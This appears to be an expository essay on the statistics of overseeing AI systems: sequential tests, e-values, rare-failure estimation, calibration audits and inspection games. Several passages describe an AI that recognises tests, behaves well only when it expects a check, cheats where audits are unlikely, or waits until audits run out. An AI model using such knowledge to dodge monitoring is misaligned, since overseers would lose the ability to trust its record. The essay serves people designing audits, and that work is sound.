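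An automatic grader removes most of that labour, but the result is then only as reliable as the grader. Software testing went through the same change. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the program that judged the results.

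### What a prior belief can save

Even after a long clean record, the chance of a later failure can be high. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, for an observer with no prior opinion, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing, which is 50% when t equals t₀. By the same reasoning, after 3 million clean outputs, the chance of at least one failure in the next 3 million is about 50%.

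To claim more than the tests show, an overseer has to bring in other evidence as a prior belief. Suppose the overseer has good reason to be 90% sure that a system never fails on the tasks in question, but doesn't know how often it fails if it does. The most cautious assumption is then a failure rate just above the 1% limit, where it is hardest to detect. After n clean tests, the odds that the system never fails are 9 to 0.99^n. These odds reach 19 to 1, or 95%, after 75 tests, compared with 299 without the prior belief. An overseer who starts only 50% sure needs 293, so a weak prior belief saves almost no tests.

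*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports a saving of the same size for self-driving cars. Classical statistics require 275 million test miles without a death, and a favourable prior belief reduces this to 69 million. The saving disappears if people die during the tests, because the deaths contradict the prior belief. With 43 deaths, the same approach requires 10 to 20 times more miles than the alternatives. The effect is stronger in the simple example above, where one failure rules out perfection and leaves only the 10%, however many clean tests follow.

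In conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only the probabilities that the evidence supports, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) describe this approach in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They note that the least favourable prior depends on the test results and the exact claim. They also cite earlier research in which small departures from the assumption that failures are independent changed the conclusions significantly.

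Justifying the 90% is harder. The developer's record might support it. If a method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor starts with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A 90% belief would require eight successes in a row. Each earlier system would have to be comparable to the new one, and the assessor would have to know that each had met the requirement, which testing alone could not have shown. AI developers release new models largely because they differ from the old ones, so the comparison is likely to be weak.

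Formal proof is another source of evidence, but a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even all these kinds of evidence combined would usually fall far short of the most extreme reliability requirements. One response is to avoid depending on such reliability. At the time, British guidelines for nuclear plants did not let designers assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate safety mechanisms.

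### Estimating failures too rare to count

A researcher can sometimes measure how close a language model came to failing even when it behaved well, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Older software didn't provide this kind of evidence.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a test on a small set of prompts to predict failures in a larger set. The same prompt can produce different outputs, so each prompt has its own probability, q, of eliciting the bad behaviour. The researchers convert each q into a score, −log(−log q), and fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare such prompts are. They then extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

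Let q be the worst prompt's chance of eliciting the behaviour. In effect, −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose q is typically 0.01% for the worst prompt in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln q has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives a q of 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

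Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time.

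Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers also gave good forecasts. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky sample can change its slope. The method also requires future prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and an attacker who adapts to the model breaks that condition.

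Reichherzer and colleagues instead make the failure more common, measure how often it occurs, and use that to estimate the real model's failure rate. Their main example is a small open model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing. Two thousand runs usually produce no insecure comparison, before or after the fine-tuning, so counting can't show whether the fine-tuning helped. The researchers therefore reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the model's token probabilities, and continue past the original model until failures are frequent. In one batch, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. Over a certain range, the logarithm of the failure rate rises almost linearly with the amount of reversal. The researchers calculate the slope of that line from the token probabilities of the 124 failures, then extrapolate to estimate the failure rate of the real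 model.

Of 41 such estimates compared with direct counts, 37 were within a factor of three. The worst were about eight times too low and five times too high. The method estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 labelled outputs, while direct counting can require hundreds of thousands.

A second calculation on the same batch, importance sampling, weights each failure by how likely the real model would be to produce it. This method doesn't rely on a straight line, but it fails when the real model's failures take a form that the altered model rarely produces, which *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls under-coverage. On one task, the estimated rate was more than 75 times too low. An overseer can't detect under-coverage without already knowing what the real failures look like.

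Other methods avoid altering the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and keep shifting effort towards partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure. Searching for inputs that trigger a failure is less dependable for the rarest behaviours. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, such searches often find no trigger and so return an estimate of zero.

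None of these methods gives the guarantee that a clean random sample does, because the overseer has to assume that a pattern found where failures are common enough to measure continues where they are rarer. Reichherzer and colleagues' method also requires the token probabilities of two versions of the model, which an outside overseer may not have. They tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code.

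### Are better models harder to audit?

Some models state how confident they are in each answer. An overseer could accept the confident answers and check the rest, provided the model is calibrated, meaning it is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) studies how many labelled answers it takes to measure a model's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy.

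For a model with error rate ε and m labelled answers, the best precision that any method can guarantee is about

(Lε/m)^(1/3)

apart from a logarithmic factor. The constant L limits how fast the gap can change as confidence changes, and the lower bound also assumes that much of the model's confidence lies near 1 − ε. The cube root makes precision expensive. Halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many labels, whereas for a simple failure rate it takes four. The reason is that the gap may differ at each level of confidence, so the overseer has to divide the labels among many narrow bands. On MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions, a model with 16% errors and an L of 1.4 has an uncertainty of about 0.025 in its calibration error, against 0.006 in its accuracy.

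With a fixed number of labels, the formula implies that better models are easier to audit, because the uncertainty shrinks as ε falls. Wang's conclusion that they are harder to audit holds only if the overseer chooses to require uncertainty that shrinks in proportion to the error rate, which is reasonable in some settings. Reducing the uncertainty to ε takes about L/ε² labels, so auditing a model with a 1% error rate takes a hundred times as many labels as auditing one with a 10% error rate.

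Wang also finds that miscalibration is undetectable below a threshold where m × ε, the number of labels times the error rate, is about 1. For a calibration gap as large as the error rate, each label provides on average about 1.44 × ε bits of evidence, so the total stays small until m reaches roughly 1/ε. At that point the overseer expects to have seen one error and has a 37% chance of having seen none, so the threshold is closely related to the rule of three. The threshold applies to overconfidence, because an overseer who has seen no errors can't show that a model makes too many, but some underconfidence can be detected below it. If a model is right 99% of the time but claims only 50% confidence, ten labelled answers will probably all be right, which would happen to a calibrated model only about once in a thousand tries.

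An overseer can reduce the number of labels needed by using the model's confidence to choose which answers to label. Wang gives a rate of √(ε/m) for this method, which doesn't depend on L. In the MMLU example, a precision of 0.01 would take 1,600 labels instead of 224,000. Experiments on three models fit the formula, with errors of 0.008 to 0.009 from 2,000 chosen questions. However, the proof is incomplete. It uses the limit on how fast the calibration gap can change to conclude that the gap can stay near zero only over a narrow range of confidence, but a gap that stays near zero everywhere also obeys that limit. The experiments therefore support the gain for these three models, but the proof doesn't establish it for all models that meet the stated conditions.

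Another theorem shows that an overseer without labels can't guarantee a good estimate of a model's calibration error, however much unlabelled data they have. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two worlds, yet be perfectly calibrated in one and badly miscalibrated in the other because different answers are correct. Any estimate that ignores the correct answers would be the same in both worlds, so in at least one of them it would be off by at least half the difference between the two true calibration errors.

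A judge's knowledge of the subject is evidence even without the correct answers, although the overseer needs some labelled cases to find out how good that evidence is. Wang therefore goes too far in inferring that self-evaluation provides no information about calibration and that the limit also rules out AI judges who lack the correct answers. By the same argument, a mathematician who marked exams without an answer key would learn nothing about the students, since in principle any answer might be the correct one. In Wang's experiments, a model's confidence usually failed to predict the size of its calibration gap. But the reported statistics imply that some of these comparisons used only three to five bands of confidence, too few to detect anything but a very strong relationship.

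The paper also claims that the effort needed for verification grows exponentially with the number of steps in an AI pipeline. This follows only in the worst case, where L multiplies at every step, and the claim is about calibration. An overseer who wants to bound the failure rate of the whole pipeline can sample its final outputs, and the formula (1 − p)^n is the same regardless of the number of steps.

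### Tasks and behaviour outside the sample

A clean sample bounds the failure rate only on the distribution it came from. If one task in a thousand involves payment code, a random sample of 299 tasks has a 74% chance of containing none. The AI could fail at every payment task and still have an overall failure rate far below 1%. To support the same claim about payment code, an overseer needs another 299 clean checks, all sampled from payment tasks.

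If an AI handles each kind of task equally well in testing and in use, and no kind is more than k times as common in use as in testing, its failure rate in use is at most k times its rate in testing. No such limit exists for tasks missing from the tests. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same difficulty in ordinary software, where an operating system could be far more reliable at one site than another, and engineers had no way to predict the difference.

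The calculation fails if the model can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it detects one. It then passes every test, as a trustworthy model would, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1 and even 3 million clean results leave the overseer's odds unchanged. The overseer can avoid giving the model this cue by randomly sampling real work after the AI has delivered it, although the model may still adjust its behaviour to how often it expects a check.

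## Stopping as soon as the evidence suffices

An overseer who plans to check 181 outputs and finds ten failures among the first twenty has little reason to check the rest. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out when an inspector can stop. In his sequential probability ratio test, the inspector uses the results so far to decide after each check whether to accept, reject or continue. The test usually requires far fewer checks than a fixed sample with the same risks of error.

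### Wald's test

Suppose the overseer wants to accept an AI that fails on 1% of tasks and reject one that fails on 5%, with about a 5% risk of each mistake. The overseer keeps a likelihood ratio, which starts at 1. Each check multiplies the ratio by the probability of the result at a 5% failure rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A pass multiplies the ratio by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. A failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01, or 5.

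Let α be the tolerated risk of rejecting the good system and β the tolerated risk of accepting the bad one. The overseer then

- rejects the AI once the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, here 19;
- accepts it once the ratio falls to β/(1 − α), here 1/19;
- checks another output as long as the ratio stays between the two.

These thresholds limit wrongful rejection because every series of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as probable at a failure rate of 5% as at 1%. The bad system is therefore at least 19 times as likely to be rejected as the good one. Its chance of rejection can't exceed 100%, so the good system's can't exceed 1/19, or about 5.3%. The same argument with the two systems swapped limits the chance of accepting the bad one.

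The overseer can accept the claim after 72 passes in a row. Each failure offsets about 39 passes, so it delays acceptance by about 40 checks, including the failed one.

| Failures so far | Accept when total checks reach | Reject if the latest failure came within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 112 | – |
| 2 | 152 | 8 checks |
| 3 | 192 | 48 checks |
| 4 | 232 | 88 checks |

To estimate the average length of the test, Wald divided the evidence it needs by the evidence an average check supplies. At a failure rate of 1%, the average check adds

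0.99 × ln(0.99/0.95) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.05) ≈ 0.0247

to the logarithm of the odds for acceptance. The test ends at ln 19, or 2.94, about 95% of the time and at −2.94 the rest of the time, for an average of 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0247 gives about 107 checks. At a failure rate of 5%, the average check supplies 0.0413 in the other direction, so the estimate is 64. A fixed sample that keeps both risks within 5% takes 181 checks, with up to four failures allowed.

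Wald's estimate assumes that the ratio stops exactly at a threshold. In this example, a failure multiplies the ratio by five and often carries it well past 19. An exact calculation gives an average of 112 checks for the good system and 79 for the bad one, which is still 38% and 56% fewer than the fixed sample requires. The risk of rejecting the good system drops to about 3%.

In 1948, Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error risks this low needs fewer checks on average at either of the two failure rates. The theorem assumes independent checks and a constant failure rate, and it covers only the two rates the overseer chose. For a system that fails 2.5% of the time, the evidence from passes and failures roughly cancels out, so the test takes about 160 checks on average. A single test can run longer than the fixed sample, since accepting a system after three failures takes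 192 checks and Wald's rule sets no upper limit on the number of checks.

### Why repeated looks at a p-value mislead

Most researchers report p-values instead of likelihood ratios. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis under test, called the null hypothesis, is true. Someone who fixes the sample size in advance and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5% will reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time.

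That figure assumes one look at the data. With two evenly spaced looks, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 5% is about 8%. With ten looks it is 19%, and with a hundred it is 37%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who looks after every observation and keeps collecting data is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. This happens even though the running average settles down, because a p-value depends on the average's distance from its expected value in standard errors, and the standard error shrinks too. That distance therefore keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed threshold.

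One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at every look. Under a rule Stuart Pocock devised for clinical trials, an experimenter who plans ten looks uses a p-value threshold of about 1% at each one, which keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. The experimenter has to set the number of looks beforehand.

### Evidence as a bettor's wealth

E-values remove that restriction. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a 2026 review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

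Suppose the overseer wants to rule out that an AI fails at least 5% of the time. The overseer starts with one unit of play money and bets before each check that the output will pass. One possible bet multiplies the overseer's wealth by 0.99/0.95 after a pass and by 0.01/0.05 after a failure. If the failure rate is exactly 5%, the expected multiple is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1

so the game is fair. If the failure rate is higher, the overseer loses money on average. This wealth is Wald's ratio turned upside down, and the overseer may accept the AI once it reaches 1/δ. With a risk limit of 5%, that means a wealth of 20, which takes 73 passes in a row.

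The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality. Suppose 1,000 overseers each start with one unit, play this game against an AI whose failure rate is 5% or more, and stop if they reach 20 units. No betting or stopping strategy can make a fair or losing game profitable on average, so their expected total is at most 1,000 units, however long they play. Because no one's holdings can fall below zero, that total would exceed 1,000 if more than 50 overseers were expected to reach 20 units. Each overseer therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

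The inequality covers the whole history of the game, so the reason for stopping doesn't matter. An overseer can look at the results after every check, stop when the budget runs out, or extend a test that looks promising. An overseer who stops with a wealth of 20 must have reached 20, which happens at most 5% of the time if the AI is bad.

The size of the bet determines how soon a good AI passes. An overseer who stakes everything on each check multiplies the wealth by 1/0.95 with each pass and reaches 20 after 59 passes, the same number a fixed sample needs, but loses everything at the first failure. The more cautious bet needs 73 passes and keeps a fifth of the wealth after a failure. Polson and colleagues prove that the average length of such a test is about log(1/δ) divided by the average growth of the log-wealth per check, plus a smaller correction. For an AI that fails 1% of the time,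 this comes to about 121 checks with the more cautious bet.

A badly chosen bet wastes checks, but the guarantee still holds. If the AI fails 3% of the time, the bet above tends to shrink the overseer's wealth in the long run, even though the failure rate is below 5%. Each failure divides the wealth by five, while the 32 or so passes between failures multiply it by only about 3.8. A bet suited to a 3% rate would gather enough evidence after about 610 checks on average. The overseer can adjust the bet as results come in, as long as they set each bet before seeing its result. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the overseer can also average several e-values for the same hypothesis and get a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another.

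Bayesian methods offer a different way to stop early. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies them to language models, relying on the principle that a posterior probability depends on the prior and the data but not on why data collection ended. The overseer must be able to defend the prior, though, and the posterior doesn't by itself limit how often the overseer will accept a bad system. Ville's inequality gives that limit without a prior.

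### How election audits use the same idea

Risk-limiting election audits show how a sequential test works when the result matters to people who distrust one another. The null hypothesis is that the reported winner lost. In a two-candidate race, this means the reported winner's true vote share was one half or less, as *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) sets out. Officials draw paper ballots at random, read them by hand and stop when the evidence against the null hypothesis is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot.

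In a method called BRAVO, the auditor bets according to the reported result. Suppose the winner reportedly got 56% of the vote and the loser 44%. Each ballot for the winner multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.56/0.50, or 1.12, and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.44/0.50, or 0.88. If the true vote were tied, these bets would be fair. With a risk limit of 5%, the audit stops when the auditor's wealth reaches 20 times its starting value.

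If the reported result is right, the average number of ballots is about

2 × ln(1/δ)/m²

where m is the margin as a share of the vote. A 12-point margin takes about 415 ballots. A 2-point margin takes about 15,000, and a margin of 0.2 points takes about 1.5 million, if the electorate is that large. Halving the margin quadruples the work because each ballot then favours the winner only half as strongly, while the random variation stays the same.

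The same square appears in a simpler rule that Rivest (2017), in *ClipAudit*, proposed. With a ballots for the winner and b for the loser in the sample, the audit stops when

a − b ≥ β√(a + b)

where β is a constant that depends on the risk limit and the number of ballots cast. In a sample of n ballots, the winner's lead is typically about m × n, so the rule takes roughly β²/m² ballots. Unlike BRAVO, it doesn't use the reported margin.

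Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that the Democrat James Talarico had won the Senate race by 12 points, or about 1.19 million votes. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice in public to select ballots at random, and counties then compared the paper ballots with the reported results. At that margin, BRAVO would need to examine an average of only about 415 of the roughly 10 million ballots.

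Georgia counted far more ballots that month. Officials hand-counted over a million in an audit of 20 contests, including all statewide and congressional races, according to Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). Each contest needs its own evidence, and one close contest can require more counting than all the others combined. The hand count matched the reported results in 99.98% of vote opportunities. Whether that is close enough depends on the margin. A misread ballot changes the margin between two candidates by at most two votes, so an error rate of 0.02% could shift it by at most about 0.04 percentage points.

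The dice rolls in the Texas audit made a small sample trustworthy, because nobody who tampered with the count could have known which ballots would be checked. Critics wanted a count of every ballot, and one of them, the podcaster Joe Oltmann, objected that "a dice roll is not an audit". Another critic, the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, also wanted officials to check whether voters were eligible, but that is a separate claim that no recount would settle. The audit also has to start from an accurate record, so *RiLACS* (2021) makes its guarantee conditional on a trustworthy paper trail.

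The size of the first sample doesn't affect the risk. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that officials can start small if they measure the strength of the evidence properly and expand the audit whenever the evidence is weak, up to a full hand count. Because officials can count every ballot if they need to, a correct result will always pass eventually. An overseer who can't redo an AI's work may have to leave some true claims unconfirmed.

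*Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (2026) gives a newer method for checking a reported majority across a whole parliament. For that majority to be false, the results in several seats usually have to be wrong at once. The method multiplies the wealth from bets in separate seats and applies Ville's inequality to the product, so moderate evidence from each of several seats can combine into strong evidence for the majority.

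### Searching for an AI's weak spots

Election auditors draw ballots at random, but people who test AI systems usually search for failures. They try a few cases, notice a weakness and try more of the same kind, so the resulting failure rate is a poor guide to the rate in ordinary use. Zhou and colleagues show that such a search can still support rigorous conclusions if the tester chooses a different hypothesis to test.

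The null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. A failure mode is a group of cases that makes up at least a given share of the total and on which accuracy falls below a chosen threshold. At each step, the auditor picks a group, bets that accuracy there is below the threshold, draws a random case from the group and scores the answer. If there is no failure mode, the auditor cannot expect to profit from any bet, whichever groups they pick. An auditor who starts with a wealth of 1 and reaches 20 has therefore established a failure mode with at most a 5% risk of error.

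Suppose the threshold is 83% and the system is right only 60% of the time on one group of cases. An auditor who suspects this can multiply the wealth by 0.60/0.83 after each right answer in that group and by 0.40/0.17 after each wrong one. The wealth then reaches 20 after about 20 to 25 cases from that group on average, even if the system's overall accuracy is well above 83%.

Zhou and colleagues first tried this on GPQA questions with simulated failures concentrated in advanced chemistry. An auditor who knew where the failures were could find them by checking as few as 15 to 25 cases. They then audited a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. It agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that was given only numerical representations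 of the queries, without their category labels, learned to concentrate on the weak categories.

A pass is harder to justify than a rejection. To pass a system, the auditor has to reject a second hypothesis, that the search will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases. The researchers prove that before the auditor has used this budget, no valid test can be more likely to pass a system that should pass than one that shouldn't, because the next case might still expose a failure mode. Even after m cases, a pass shows only that this particular search found no failure mode. In the GPQA experiment, auditors with a plan fixed in advance often passed systems that had failure modes. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the search would eventually find any failure mode that exists, and the proof of that connection holds in the limit as the budget grows to infinity.

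### Measuring accuracy with fewer questions

Sequential methods can also reduce the number of questions an ordinary benchmark needs. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied Pocock's rule to existing results from 206 models that handle both images and text. They stopped testing a model once the 95% confidence interval for its score was narrow enough. Reaching ±2.5 points took 20% of the 14,400 questions, and reaching ±1.5 points took about half. Asking every question narrowed the interval only to about ±1.35 points.

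Much of the 80% saving comes from accepting a wider interval. Someone who knew in advance how many questions a ±2.5-point interval required could have asked that many and done about as well. The advantage of the sequential rule is that it works without knowing that number in advance.

The researchers also compared 1,000 pairs drawn from the top 50 models. A fixed sample of about 1,200 questions separated 55% of the pairs with 95% confidence, and the sequential test separated 76%. The comparison is uneven because the sequential test could use the whole benchmark for a close pair. It usually skipped at least 60% of the questions when two models differed by more than 2 points, but typically used all of them when the gap was less than 1.2 points. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also finds that the reduction in questions depends on difficulty.

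Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use betting to produce an interval for a model's accuracy that stays valid at every step. In effect, they assign each possible accuracy a bettor who bets against it, and they discard that value if the bettor's wealth reaches 20. The remaining values form the interval. By Ville's inequality, the bettor against the true value has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the interval has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value at every step.

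They also tried to choose the most informative questions by using earlier models' results to predict how the new model would answer. Wrong predictions leave the interval valid but make it shrink more slowly. Strongly favoring certain questions can also slow it, because each answer to a rarely chosen question has to count for more to keep the estimate unbiased, and a bettor who could lose heavily on one answer has to bet less. In tests on synthetic data, choosing questions uniformly at random was often competitive with the more elaborate rules, and no rule was best in every test.

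Other researchers use stopping rules while a model is still producing answers. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a system that samples many answers to one question and stops when a leading answer has enough support. A version with Wald's test worked well in practice, but Wald's error guarantee doesn't hold in this setting. A second version runs a separate bet for each answer and does have a guarantee. In one example on MATH-500, with a cap of 512 samples, the method was 8.2 points more accurate than choosing the highest-scoring sample and used 61.7% less of the sampling budget. The guarantee concerns which answer would win a clear majority under the model's own weighted vote, and that answer can still be wrong. Of the answers that the system certified early, 94.5% were correct.

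### When one result predicts the next

E-values don't require independent results, but they do require every bet to be fair or unfavourable under the null hypothesis, given everything that has happened so far. Suppose an AI fails every task on 5% of days and no tasks on the other days, so its long-run failure rate is 5%. An overseer who makes all the checks on one day has a 95% chance of seeing 73 passes in a row and reaching a wealth of 20, although the guarantee seemed to limit that chance to 5%. The guarantee doesn't apply because, after the first pass, every other check that day is certain to pass, which makes the later bets favourable to the overseer.

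Related cases cause a milder form of the same problem. If an evaluation asks twenty questions about the same document, one misreading can spoil all twenty answers, and shuffling the questions doesn't make the answers independent. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models read financial charts, calculates e-values for whole episodes instead of for the comparisons within them. Treating each episode as one bet solves the problem if the episodes themselves are independent, but it leaves the overseer with far fewer bets.

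The same approach works for teams of agents. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. If each fails on 5% of missions, both fail on about 4.7%, compared with 0.25% if their failures were independent. An overseer who multiplies the separate failure rates will therefore rely too much on the second agent as a safeguard. The researchers' sequential certificate avoids this calculation by scoring the outcome of the whole system. In their tests, it gave a wrong certification at most 4.71% of the time, against a limit of 5%, whatever fraction of the wealth they bet.

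Testing each step separately can also underestimate a danger that takes several steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that can complete each step of a two-step task only when a hidden condition holds. If it holds in 1% of campaigns, tests of either step alone show a 1% success rate. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the agent completes the task once in 10,000 campaigns, but it actually does so once in 100 because the same condition enables both steps.

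Even without a hidden condition, how much a clean record proves depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. In one example, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four steps. If every failure in use sends it back to the start, this record supports the claim, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1% over 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

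Random sampling from finished work removes much of the difficulty. If an overseer waits until the end of the year and samples outputs at random from the whole year, each draw has the same chance of finding a failure, apart from a small correction for outputs already drawn. Clusters of failures then don't weaken the guarantee, just as an election audit still works when neighbours vote alike. The conclusion doesn't extend to the next year's work unless the AI and its tasks stay much the same.

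## Random audits of an AI that adapts to being audited

The methods for estimating a failure rate assume that checking doesn't change it. But an AI that learns from audits or foresees them may cheat less, or may cheat only where it doesn't expect an audit. The overseer then has to work out how often to audit so that the AI gains more from honest work than from cheating.

Suppose cheating on a task is worth g to the AI if nobody detects it. If an audit detects it, the AI loses that gain and also pays a penalty L. The overseer audits each task with probability a, and an audit detects cheating with probability d. The overall chance of detection is ad, so the expected payoff from cheating is

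(1 − ad) × g − ad × L

Taking the payoff from honest work as zero, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

a ≥ g/(d(g + L))

If an AI gains 1 from undetected cheating and loses 9 when caught, an overseer whose audits always detect cheating has to audit 10% of tasks to remove the incentive to cheat. If audits detect only half of the cheating, the overseer has to audit 20%. If they detect less than a tenth, even auditing every task isn't enough.

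The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula. To be fairly sure of finding one bad file among 1,000, an overseer has to check nearly all of them, but checking slightly more than 100 at random is enough to make planting the file worse for the agent, on average, than not planting it. An agent that plants it anyway will still succeed almost nine times in ten, so the smaller audit works only if the agent responds to the odds.

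### When the auditor has incentives too

In an inspection game, the inspector also responds to incentives. Suppose the inspector loses 1 point for each inspection and gains 20 for each violation it catches. If the AI cheats on fewer than 5% of tasks, the inspector loses more than it gains on average by inspecting, so it stops. The AI then benefits from cheating and does it more often, which makes inspections worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random. The inspector checks 10% of tasks, which makes cheating and honesty equally good for the AI. The AI cheats on 5% of tasks, which makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good for the inspector.

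Raising the penalty from 9 to 99 lowers the equilibrium inspection rate to 1%. The cheating rate stays at 5%, because it depends only on the inspector's costs and rewards. Undetected cheating rises from 4.5% to 4.95% of tasks.

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, used this kind of game to challenge the economics of punishment. Spengler, a researcher at the University of York, recounts that Gary Becker had argued in 1968 that the best deterrent combines the highest possible penalty with the least possible detection. Tsebelis replied that this holds only if the chance of detection is fixed, and the police can change it. In the inspection game, cheaper inspections or larger rewards for inspectors reduce cheating. In the example above, raising the value of a catch from 20 to 100 lowers the cheating rate from 5% to 1%. Less effective inspections increase cheating. *Inspection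 and crime prevention* (2013) describes a version of the game in which inspections sometimes miss violations. If they miss half and a catch is still worth 20, the inspector needs twice as many violations to break even, so the equilibrium cheating rate doubles to 10%.

Later work disputes how far the paradox applies. Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that harsher punishment may affect offending. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, replaced rational players with populations whose members copy more successful peers. In this model, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the equilibrium when populations are very large. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one behaviour. That behaviour is more likely to be crime when penalties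 are high or very light, and crime is most likely to take over when penalties are intermediate.

One of their results is a warning for anyone who trains an AI auditor. When there are very few inspectors, the outcome depends on how common crime is at the start, not on the penalty. If crime starts out rare, all the inspectors learn that inspecting isn't worthwhile and stop. Nobody is then left inspecting for others to copy, so inspection never returns and everyone becomes a criminal.

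### Committing to an audit rate

An overseer can avoid the equilibrium by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. At a rate of 11%, with perfect detection, the AI in the example loses 0.1 on average each time it cheats, so it never cheats. One extra percentage point of auditing reduces the cheating rate from 5% to zero. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) proves that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment.

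A promise to continue auditing is hard to keep, because once the AI is honest, every audit finds nothing, and an overseer with a tight budget will want to stop. Public procedures, such as the dice rolls in the Texas election audit, make it harder to stop quietly. But committing in advance isn't always the best choice. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus Flexibility* finds that an enforcer sometimes does better by letting the offender move first and then matching its effort to the actual level of violations.

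An AI that can see audits happening may wait until they run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a limited number of visits. Suppose an overseer has one audit for ten tasks, the AI intends to cheat once, and the gain and penalty are again 1 and 9. The best schedule gives each of the first nine tasks a 1-in-19 chance of being audited and otherwise saves the audit for the last task. If the overseer commits to this schedule, the AI stays honest while the audit remains unused. But the overseer has a 9-in-19 chance of using it before the last task, after which the AI can cheat safely. An overseer who can wait until all ten tasks are finished and pick one at random avoids this problem, because each task keeps its 10% chance of being audited.

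### Letting the report decide

So far, every task has had the same chance of an audit, or a chance that depended only on timing. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend studied contracts in which the audit depends on what the other party reports, a problem known as costly state verification. A lender can't see a borrower's profits but can pay to inspect the books. Under a simple debt contract, the lender inspects them whenever the borrower claims to be unable to repay in full, and only then. The borrower gains nothing by making that claim falsely, and the lender pays for inspections only when business is bad. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png later studied random audits of such reports, which can keep people honest at a lower cost. If an AI gets faster approval for changes it labels routine, an overseer could similarly audit more of those changes and few of the ones it labels risky.

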